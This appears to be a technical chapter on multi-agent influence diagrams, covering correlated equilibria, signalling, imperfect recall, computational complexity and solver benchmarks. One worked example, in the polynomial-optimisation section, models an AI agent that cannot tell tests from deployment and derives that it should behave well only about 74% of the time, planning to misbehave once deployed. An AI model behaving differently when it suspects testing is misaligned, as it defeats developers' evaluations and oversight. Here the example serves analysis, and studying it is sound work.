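Suppose a mediator picks one of the three outcomes in which at least one driver swerves, each with equal probability, and tells each driver only their own instruction. A driver told to go straight knows that the other will swerve, so obeying gives 7 and disobeying gives 6. A driver told to swerve considers the other equally likely to swerve or go straight, so swerving is worth ½ · 6 + ½ · 2 = 4 and going straight is worth ½ · 7 + ½ · 0 = 3½. Both drivers therefore obey, and each has an expected payoff of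 ⅓ · (6 + 2 + 7) = 5.

Their total of 10 is more than they could get from any Nash equilibrium or from drawing lots between Nash equilibria. The arrangement depends on secrecy, because if the mediator announced publicly that both should swerve, each would go straight instead. After a public recommendation, the agents all know the whole profile, so they will obey only if it is a Nash equilibrium. Public recommendations can therefore produce only averages of Nash equilibrium payoffs.

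The modeller draws a dotted edge from C to every decision if the recommendations are public, and puts a filter between C and each agent if they are private. For Alice's decision A and Bob's decision B, the filters are C_A, which contains only Alice's part of the profile, and C_B, which contains only Bob's. The edges run C → C_A → A and C → C_B → B. The path C_A ← C → C_B is open as long as nobody observes C, so Alice can use her recommendation to infer what Bob's is likely to be.

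### Recommendations that arrive one at a time

Even a private recommendation may give an agent more information than it needs. In a correlated equilibrium, the agent receives its complete policy at the start, including instructions for contexts that will never arise. *Extensive-form correlated equilibrium* (von Stengel and Forges, 2008) introduced a version for game trees with perfect recall in which the device still draws a move for every information set before play, but a player learns each move only on reaching its information set.

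Fox and colleagues adapt the idea to influence diagrams as the MAID correlated equilibrium, or MAID-CE. The modeller adds a variable C for the mediator and a filter C_D for each decision D. The value of C is a pure policy profile, drawn at the start. When an agent reaches D in some context, C_D shows it only the action that the profile prescribes there. If an agent disobeys, the mediator stops advising it but continues to advise the others. The distribution of C is a MAID-CE if everyone obeying is a Nash equilibrium of this enlarged game.

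The agent knows less each time it considers disobeying, so fewer deviations are profitable and more outcomes are possible. Every correlated equilibrium outcome remains available. (The cost of finding the two kinds of equilibrium also differs.)

Staggering the recommendations also means that forgetful agents don't have to remember a plan. Under a mixed policy, Bob must remember on game day which plan he drew. A mediator can instead toss the coin and tell him "heads" both when he submits his move and when he confirms it. He can then match his moves without remembering the first recommendation or how he responded to it.

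### A job market with free signals

Fox and colleagues compare the two equilibria in a variant of the job-market game. Alice is hard-working or lazy with equal probability. She sends Bob one of two signals, a or ā, neither of which directly reduces her payoff. Bob sees the signal but not her temperament, and decides whether to hire her. Alice gets 4 from being hired if she is hard-working, 6 if she is lazy, and 0 if she is not hired. Bob gets 10 from hiring a hard worker, 0 from hiring a lazy one and 6 from hiring nobody, so he wants to hire only if the probability that Alice is hard-working is at least 3/5.

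Each agent has four pure policies, which give these expected payoffs, with Alice's first:

| Alice's policy | Always hire | Hire after a | Hire after ā | Never hire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always a | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 0, 6 | 0, 6 |
| a if hard-working, ā if lazy | 5, 5 | 2, 8 | 3, 3 | 0, 6 |
| ā if hard-working, a if lazy | 5, 5 | 3, 3 | 2, 8 | 0, 6 |
| Always ā | 5, 5 | 0, 6 | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |

For example, if Alice sends *a* only when she is hard-working and Bob hires after *a*, Alice expects ½ · 4 = 2 and Bob expects ½ · 10 + ½ · 6 = 8.

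In every correlated equilibrium, Alice gets 0 and Bob gets 6. Fox derives this from the 24 inequalities in the definition, but there is a shorter argument. Suppose the mediator has recommended a policy to Alice, and she works out how likely each signal is to get her the job. Both types of Alice want the job, and neither loses utility by sending either signal. If one signal is more likely to succeed, both types will send it, and if the signals are equally likely to succeed, her choice doesn't affect her chances. Either way, a lazy Alice is as likely to get the job as a hard-working one.

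Call that probability h. When Bob hires, he gains 4 on a hard worker compared with hiring nobody, and loses 6 on a lazy one. His expected payoff is therefore

6 + ½h · 4 − ½h · 6 = 6 − h

Bob can always get 6 by ignoring the mediator and never hiring, so h must be 0.

Fox and colleagues describe all these equilibria as pooling, meaning that both types of Alice send the same signal, but their inequalities also allow some equilibria in which the types signal differently. Suppose a hard-working Alice always sends a and a lazy one sends it two-thirds of the time. After seeing a, Bob thinks she is hard-working with probability ½ / (½ + ½ · ⅔) = 3/5, which leaves him just willing to reject her. The signals then carry some information, but too little for Bob to hire either type.

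### A signal that works as a password

With staggered recommendations, both agents can do better. The mediator secretly picks a signal s uniformly at random. If Alice is hard-working, the mediator recommends that she send s. If she is lazy, it recommends a signal chosen independently of s. It then recommends that Bob hire her if her signal matches s and reject her otherwise.

A hard-working Alice obeys, because s gets her the job and the other signal doesn't. A lazy Alice knows nothing about s, so either signal matches it with probability ½ and she has no reason to disobey. When Bob receives a recommendation to hire, the probability that Alice is hard-working is

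(½ · 1) / (½ · 1 + ½ · ½) = ⅔

Hiring her is then worth ⅔ · 10 + ⅓ · 0 = 20/3, which is more than 6. If the signal doesn't match, Alice must be lazy, and Bob prefers to reject her. Everyone therefore obeys. Alice gets the job for certain if she is hard-working and half the time if she is lazy, so she expects

½ · 4 + ½ · (½ · 6) = 3½

Bob receives a recommendation to hire with probability ½ + ½ · ½ = ¾, so he expects

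¾ · 20/3 + ¼ · 6 = 6½

More signals would make the password harder to guess. With n signals, Alice would expect 2 + 3/n and Bob 8 − 3/n. As n grows, these values approach the 2 and 8 they would get if Bob could see her temperament.

The improvement in this example comes entirely from when Alice receives her recommendation. Alice and Bob each make only one decision, so both have perfect recall. The mediator's threat to stop giving advice has no effect, because neither of them acts again after disobeying.

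To see why, suppose the mediator uses the same distribution but gives Alice her whole policy before she learns her temperament. A quarter of the time, the policy is "a if hard-working, ā if lazy", and Alice can tell from it that s is a. If she turns out to be lazy, she will send a anyway and be sure of the job, which raises her expected payoff under this recommendation from 2 to 5. The timing doesn't matter for Bob, who would still want to hire after a match and reject after a mismatch even if he learned s at the start.

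The threat to withhold advice would matter if Alice had an earlier decision. Suppose a hard-working Alice must first choose whether to take a course that lowers her payoff by 1 and that Bob can't observe. If the mediator recommends the course and she skips it, the mediator withholds its later advice and she has to guess the password, so her expected payoff from the job falls from 4 to 2. She is better off taking the course and getting 3, even though the course itself doesn't benefit her.

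All this assumes that the mediator can check Alice's temperament. If she only had to claim to be hard-working, a lazy Alice would make the same claim and receive the password too. Bob would then learn nothing from a match and would expect only 5 from hiring her.

The mediator must also keep what it learns about Alice from affecting its advice to Bob. C_A needs an edge from Alice's temperament X, because her recommendation depends on it. C_B needs an edge from her signal A but has none from X. Viewed as a player, the mediator knows X when it advises Alice and has forgotten it by the time it advises Bob. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* cites work by Zhang and Sandholm that models mediators as players with imperfect recall, and notes that such forgetting can protect the other players' private information.

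## Computing best responses and equilibria

The best method for solving a MAID depends on what its agents forget. If every agent has sufficient recall, an analyst can split the game into parts and solve them in order. A forgetful agent may have to choose several decision rules together, so the analyst lists its pure policies and solves a matrix game. For an absent-minded agent, the analyst must maximise a polynomial in the agent's action probabilities, and the best probabilities may lie strictly between 0 and 1.

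### Working backwards through the parts of a game

Hammond and colleagues give a procedure for the first case, adapted from Koller and Milch:

1. Start with any profile that gives every action positive probability.
2. Group together the decision rules that lie on a common cycle in the mechanised graph. A rule on no cycle forms a group by itself.
3. Pick a group that doesn't depend on any unsolved group.
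4. If the group has one rule, choose the best action in each context. If it has several, convert that part of the game into a tree and find an equilibrium of the tree.
5. Fix the rules just found, so that those decisions become chance variables, and return to step 3.

In the taxi game, each group has one rule. In the job-market game, the worker's rule and the firm's rule are in the same group, so the analyst has to solve them together in a tree.

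The trees in step 4 branch only on the group's decisions and the variables observed at them, so they can be much smaller than a tree for the whole game. Suppose ten pairs of players each play a separate game of matching pennies. One tree for all 20 decisions has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 leaves, while ten separate trees have 40 leaves in total. The large tree has no proper subgames, because nobody observes anything and so the later players' information sets span its branches. The separate trees are smaller because the ten games are independent, not because of imperfect recall, since each player makes only one decision.

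If an agent's own rules form a cycle, step 4 may fail because that part of the game may have no behavioural equilibrium. The analyst can then use mixed policies for that part. The correlation variable should be added before the game is split up, since this variable can connect parts that looked separate.

### Listing a forgetful agent's policies

Forgetful Bob has two decisions and observes nothing, so he has four pure policies. His payoffs are:

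| Bob submits, then confirms | Alice plays heads | Alice plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | −1 | 1 |
| Tails, tails | 1 | −1 |
| Heads, tails | −1 | −1 |
| Tails, heads | −1 | −1 |

Bob can ignore the last two rows, because an even mixture of the first two gives him 0 whatever Alice does. This leaves matching pennies. If Bob plays the first row with probability m and the second with probability 1 − m, he expects 1 − 2m when Alice plays heads and 2m − 1 when she plays tails. His worst-case expected payoff is highest at m = ½, which gives his equilibrium policy.

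For a larger zero-sum game between two agents, a linear program can do this calculation. It finds the row probabilities that maximize a number v, subject to the agent's expected payoff being at least v in every column. But the matrix grows quickly, and an agent with two available actions in each of 20 contexts has more than a million rows.

The analyst may not need all the rows. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* mentions methods that add policies one at a time when no agent is absent-minded. Suppose the analyst starts Bob's game with only "heads, heads" for Bob and heads for Alice. Bob's best response to heads is "tails, tails", and Alice's best response to that is tails, so the analyst adds a row and then a column. Each player now randomises evenly, and the search stops without adding the last two rows because no policy outside this smaller matrix does better. But each step requires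 finding a best response, which can be difficult.

### Maximising a polynomial for an absent-minded agent

An absent-minded agent's best response maximizes its expected payoff, which is the sum over all paths of each path's probability times the agent's payoff. A path's probability is the product of the probabilities along it. If the agent has one shared rule with a single context and two actions, the expected payoff is a polynomial in the probability of one action. Its maximum is at 0, at 1, or at a point in between where the slope is zero.

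For example, suppose a developer tests an AI agent twice before deploying it, and the agent can't distinguish the tests from deployment. If it misbehaves in a test, the game ends and it gets 0. Once deployed, it gets 10 for misbehaving and 1 for behaving well. If it behaves well with probability g each time, its expected payoff is

g² · (g + 10(1 − g)) = 10g² − 9g³

The payoff's slope, 20g − 27g², is zero at g = 0 and g = 20/27. The payoff is 0 at g = 0, about 1.83 at g = 20/27, and 1 at g = 1. So the agent's best policy is to behave well about 74% of the time, although it prefers to misbehave once deployed.

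With more contexts or actions, the polynomial has more variables, and it may have many local maxima. Checking them all quickly becomes impractical.

### How hard the problems are

Complexity theorists group problems by how the resources needed to solve them grow with the size of the input. Fox and colleagues use these classes:

- **NP** contains yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. For **coNP**, the same is true of a "no".
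- **PP** contains questions about whether more than half of the equally likely outcomes of a random process meet some condition. Deciding whether an event in a Bayesian network has a probability above a given threshold is one of the hardest problems in PP.
- **NP^PP** and **coNP^PP** are like NP and coNP, except that the checker can also get immediate answers to PP questions.
- **NEXPTIME** contains questions for which a "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time. The proof itself may be exponentially long.
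- **PPAD** contains certain search problems that always have a solution, although finding it may be hard.

A problem is hard for a class if a fast method for it would let us solve every problem in the class quickly, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Researchers know of no polynomial-time method for any problem that is complete for one of these classes.

Fox and colleagues' main results are:

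| Task | In general | In easier cases |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether an agent has a pure policy worth more than q against fixed opponents | NP^PP-complete | NP-complete with bounded treewidth; PP-complete if the agent has few decisions with few parents |
| Decide whether a profile is a behavioural Nash equilibrium | coNP^PP-complete | coNP-complete with bounded treewidth |
| Decide whether a behavioural Nash equilibrium exists | NEXPTIME-hard | Always "yes" with sufficient recall and no shared rules |
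| Find a mixed Nash equilibrium | PPAD-hard | |
| Find a MAID correlated equilibrium | | Polynomial time with bounded treewidth and sufficient recall |

The first problem is difficult because the agent may have exponentially many policies, and calculating the expected utility of even one requires inference in a Bayesian network. NP^PP reflects both difficulties because a good policy is the proof of a "yes" answer, and checking that policy requires solving a PP problem.

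Verifying an equilibrium requires showing that no agent has a better policy. Disproving one is easier, since it takes only one agent with a better policy. The general verification problem remains coNP^PP-hard even with sufficient information. Without chance variables, expected utilities are easy to calculate, but verification is still coNP-hard.

Deciding whether a MAID has a behavioural equilibrium is NEXPTIME-hard, even without chance variables. Fox and colleagues show this using partial order games, in which a partial ordering of the moves determines which earlier moves each player sees. These games correspond to MAIDs without chance variables in which each agent has one utility variable that depends on every decision.

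Finding a mixed equilibrium is PPAD-hard because any one-shot game can be drawn as a MAID in which each agent has one decision and one utility variable, with an edge from every decision to every utility. A fast method for finding mixed equilibria in all MAIDs would therefore also find them quickly in all one-shot games.

Fox and colleagues sketch a polynomial-time method, based on linear programming, for finding a MAID correlated equilibrium, in which agents receive recommendations as they reach each decision. The method adapts earlier work by Wan Huang and Bernhard von Stengel on game trees. It requires sufficient recall, so it doesn't cover forgetful Bob. In an ordinary correlated equilibrium, agents receive whole policies, so the number of constraints can be exponential, and Fox and colleagues say it is unknown whether a polynomial-time method exists.

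### What makes a game easier

Treewidth measures how closely a graph resembles a tree. To calculate it, we connect all the parents of each variable to one another and ignore the directions of the arrows. We then add edges until every cycle of four or more variables has an edge between two variables that are not next to each other in the cycle, keeping the largest fully connected group as small as possible. The treewidth is the size of that group minus one.

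In the taxi game, the quota, the price and Alice's answer are all parents of the taxi's utility. These four variables form the largest group, so the treewidth is 3. A chain of 100 variables has treewidth 1. Inference takes time exponential in the treewidth because it needs a table for each group. If the variables in the chain are binary, each table has four entries, whereas a single table for all 100 variables would have 2¹⁰⁰.

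Treewidth is bounded if it stays below some fixed number as the game grows. Bounded treewidth makes each policy easy to evaluate, but the agent may still have too many policies to compare. If each decision is binary and has two binary parents, it has four contexts and 2⁴ = 16 pure rules. An agent with three such decisions has 16³ = 4,096 pure policies, which a computer can easily check. An agent with 30 has about 10³⁶, too many to check one by one.

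Computation is easier when each decision has few observations, because a binary decision with k binary parents has 2^(2^k) pure rules. With five parents, that is more than four billion. Bounding the treewidth also bounds the number of parents, because a variable and its parents always form a fully connected group. But the analyst still has to limit the number of decisions separately, unless the agent's rules can be solved one at a time.

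If the analyst can quickly determine whether a policy worth more than q exists, they can also find a best response. They first use binary search on q to find the highest achievable value. They then try each rule for the agent's first decision, keep one that still allows that value, and move on to the next decision. They have to keep the earlier rules fixed because rules from different best responses can conflict. Against Alice's fair coin, for example, Bob can submit heads in one best response and confirm tails in another, but doing both makes him forfeit.

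This method also finds a pure equilibrium in polynomial time when the diagram has sufficient information, each decision has few parents, and best-response questions are easy to answer. Bounded treewidth is enough to make each step fast, because the analyst chooses only one rule at a time.

Bounded treewidth is less useful once an agent has a correlation variable. Adding the variable raises the treewidth by at most 1, but the variable may need a value for each pure policy, so the tables can still be enormous.

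### Why pure policies are not always enough

Fox and colleagues' best-response problem considers only pure policies. Unless the agent is absent-minded, some pure policy does as well as any other policy. But if we ask whether the absent-minded driver can get more than 1.2, the answer is no for pure policies, even though her best behavioural policy gives her 4/3.

This also affects the proof that verifying equilibria is in coNP^PP, which uses the best-response problem to test whether an agent can gain. If an absent-minded agent is playing the best pure policy, the test may miss a better behavioural one. In the driver example, the test would accept "always continue" as an equilibrium. The proof therefore needs the assumption that no agent is absent-minded.

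### The link to polynomial optimisation

Gimbert and colleagues' 2020 construction turns any polynomial into a one-player game, so finding an absent-minded agent's best policy is as hard as maximising an arbitrary polynomial whose variables lie between 0 and 1. Take the polynomial 2x²y − 3xyz, an example from *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*. To turn it into a game, let chance pick one of its two terms with equal probability. If chance picks the first, the player faces information set x twice and y once, and gets 4 for going left every time. If chance picks the second, the player faces x, y and z once each, and gets −6 for going left every time. All other paths pay 0. If x, y and z are the probabilities of going left, the expected payoff is

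½ · 4x²y + ½ · (−6)xyz = 2x²y − 3xyz

For a single player, deciding whether some behavioural policy achieves a non-negative payoff is complete for ∃ℝ, the class of problems that reduce to deciding whether some real numbers satisfy a given set of polynomial equations and inequalities. ∃ℝ lies between NP and PSPACE, the class of problems solvable in polynomial memory. Without absent-mindedness, some pure policy is optimal, so deciding whether the player can reach a given payoff is only NP-complete.

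Approximating the optimal payoff is also hard. Tewolde and colleagues show that, unless NP equals ZPP, no method can always get within a fraction ε of the range of possible payoffs in time polynomial in 1/ε and the size of the game. ZPP is the class of problems that a randomised algorithm can solve without error in polynomial time on average, and most researchers think it is smaller than NP. The result holds even for trees of depth 3 with a single information set. Without absent-mindedness, deciding whether a given payoff is achievable is still NP-hard for trees of depth 4 with two actions at each information set.

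Finding an evidential equilibrium is NP-hard too. Causal equilibria are easier to find because they only have to satisfy the first-order conditions for a maximum. An algorithm can find an approximate one by gradually adjusting the probabilities, in time polynomial in 1/ε, where ε is the allowed error. If the error has to be exponentially small, the problem is complete for CLS, a class of search problems solvable by continuous local improvement, which researchers also believe to be hard.

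When there are two players, irrational numbers can cause difficulty even without absent-mindedness. Suppose a forgetful player in a zero-sum game chooses heads with probability x and then with probability y. The player gets 2 for two heads if the opponent chooses heads, 1 for two tails if the opponent chooses tails, and 0 otherwise. With behavioural policies, the player can guarantee

max over x, y of min(2xy, (1 − x)(1 − y)) = 6 − 4√2 ≈ 0.34

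Gimbert and colleagues use games like this to show that deciding what a player can guarantee is at least as hard as comparing a sum of square roots with an integer, a problem that nobody has proved to be in NP. The result holds even if one player has A-loss recall and the other has perfect recall.

Some games with imperfect recall are easier to solve because their payoffs produce a polynomial that could have come from a game with perfect recall. A polynomial-time algorithm can detect these cases and build the corresponding game with perfect recall, which the analyst can then solve in polynomial time.

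### Benchmarks for a single agent

*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* tests how well algorithms perform in practice. It contains 61 decision problems for a single agent, with trees ranging from 86 nodes to about 23 million:

- **Simulation (20 problems):** An agent goes through tests that it can't distinguish from deployment. There may be several test scenarios, such as city and motorway driving for an autonomous vehicle.
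- **Subgroup detection (23 problems):** An agent searches a network for hidden groups of suitable candidates, such as blood donors. For privacy, it remembers the suitable candidates it has found but forgets having checked the others. The game resembles Battleship played by someone who forgets every miss.
- **Random problems (18 problems):** The shape of the tree, the information sets and the payoffs are random.

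The paper compares eight algorithms. Gurobi, a commercial solver, searches for a global maximum and proves that it has found one. The other seven search for causal equilibria, which may only be local maxima. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the probabilities in the direction that improves expected utility fastest. Its optimistic version uses the previous direction to predict the next one, and AMSGrad adapts the size of each step to past directions.

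The remaining four algorithms are versions of regret matching, which keeps a running total, for each action, of how much better that action would have done than the current policy. It then chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals. One version, RM+, resets negative totals to zero after every step.

The driver's game illustrates how RM+ works. If she exits with probability q, exiting has value 4(1 − q) and continuing has value 4q + 2(1 − q), summed over both junctions. At q = ½, these values are 2 and 3, and their average under her policy is 2.5. Subtracting this average gives exiting a total of −0.5, which RM+ raises to 0, and continuing a total of 0.5, so she always continues in the next step. Exiting is then worth 4 and continuing 2, which changes the totals to 2 and 0.5, so q becomes 2/2.5 = 0.8. The next two values of q are about 0.344 and 0.336, close to the optimum of ⅓.

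The researchers stopped each run once it came within 10⁻⁶ of satisfying the first-order conditions, or after 6,000 steps or four hours (12 hours for the three largest detection problems). They ran every algorithm except Gurobi from 12 random starting points and reported the median. They tried four step sizes for the two versions of gradient descent and 27 settings for AMSGrad, and kept the fastest for each problem; regret matching has no settings to tune.

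| Algorithm | Problems on which it converged | Problems on which it matched the best value found | Average rank for convergence (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 27.9% | 36.1% | 8.00 |
| Gradient descent | 72.1% | 44.3% | 5.08 |
| Optimistic gradient descent | 72.1% | 44.3% | 5.84 |
| AMSGrad | 98.4% | 60.7% | 3.35 |
| Regret matching | 83.6% | 70.5% | 2.80 |
| RM+ | 90.2% | 70.5% | 2.70 |
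| Predictive regret matching | 78.7% | 73.8% | 4.24 |
| Predictive RM+ | 80.3% | 70.5% | 3.99 |

Gurobi did not finish any simulation problem with more than about 100,000 nodes, or any other problem with more than about 20,000. On the largest simulation problem, which had four million nodes, RM+ took 7 minutes, AMSGrad took 21 and ordinary gradient descent took 45. All three reached the same value.

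The paper concludes that regret matching consistently beats standard methods such as gradient descent, often by orders of magnitude. But on problems where both RM+ and gradient descent converged, their running times usually differed by less than a factor of ten. Once tuned, AMSGrad converged more often than any version of regret matching, but sometimes to a worse policy. On a detection problem with 2.2 million nodes, AMSGrad converged in 23 minutes to a value of 15.87, while RM+ took more than three hours but reached 16.36.

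None of the seven local methods is guaranteed to find the best policy. On a random problem with about 12,000 nodes, Gurobi proved in under two hours that the maximum was 1.00, while gradient descent stopped at 0.97 and RM+ at 0.93. The paper also constructs cases where these methods do arbitrarily badly. In one example, the expected payoff is 16x²(1 − x)², where x is the probability of going left. An agent would get this if it faced the same choice four times and won 16 for going left twice and then right twice. The best policy is to go left half the time, for an expected payoff of 1. Unless regret matching starts at that policy, its first step jumps to always going left or always going right. Both give 0, and it never moves again because the slope is zero at both points.

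### Software

PyCID, an open-source Python library by Hammond and colleagues, draws MAIDs, finds which decision rules depend on which others, and solves games one part at a time. The version they described in 2021 finds all pure subgame-perfect equilibria and can convert a MAID into a game tree for Gambit, an older program for solving games.

Forgetful Bob's game has no pure equilibrium for PyCID to find. Converting the game into a tree doesn't help, because the tree has no equilibrium in behavioural strategies either. The modeller can instead replace Bob's two decisions with a single decision whose actions are his four pure policies. This gives an ordinary one-shot game, which any solver for mixed equilibria can handle.

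The conversion can go wrong for absent-minded agents. The 2021 procedure puts two nodes in the same information set only if they come from the same decision variable. The driver's two junctions are separate variables, so they would be in separate information sets even though they share a decision rule. A solver would then have her continue at the first junction and exit at the second, for an expected payoff of 4, which is impossible under a shared rule.

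The modeller can avoid this by using the earlier encoding, in which the driver makes a single choice from a list of exit probabilities. With steps of 0.1, her best choice is 0.3, which gives her 1.33, close to the true maximum of 4/3. The same approach works approximately with several agents. A solver that randomises over the list produces a behavioural mixture, and the modeller can add more probabilities to improve the approximation.
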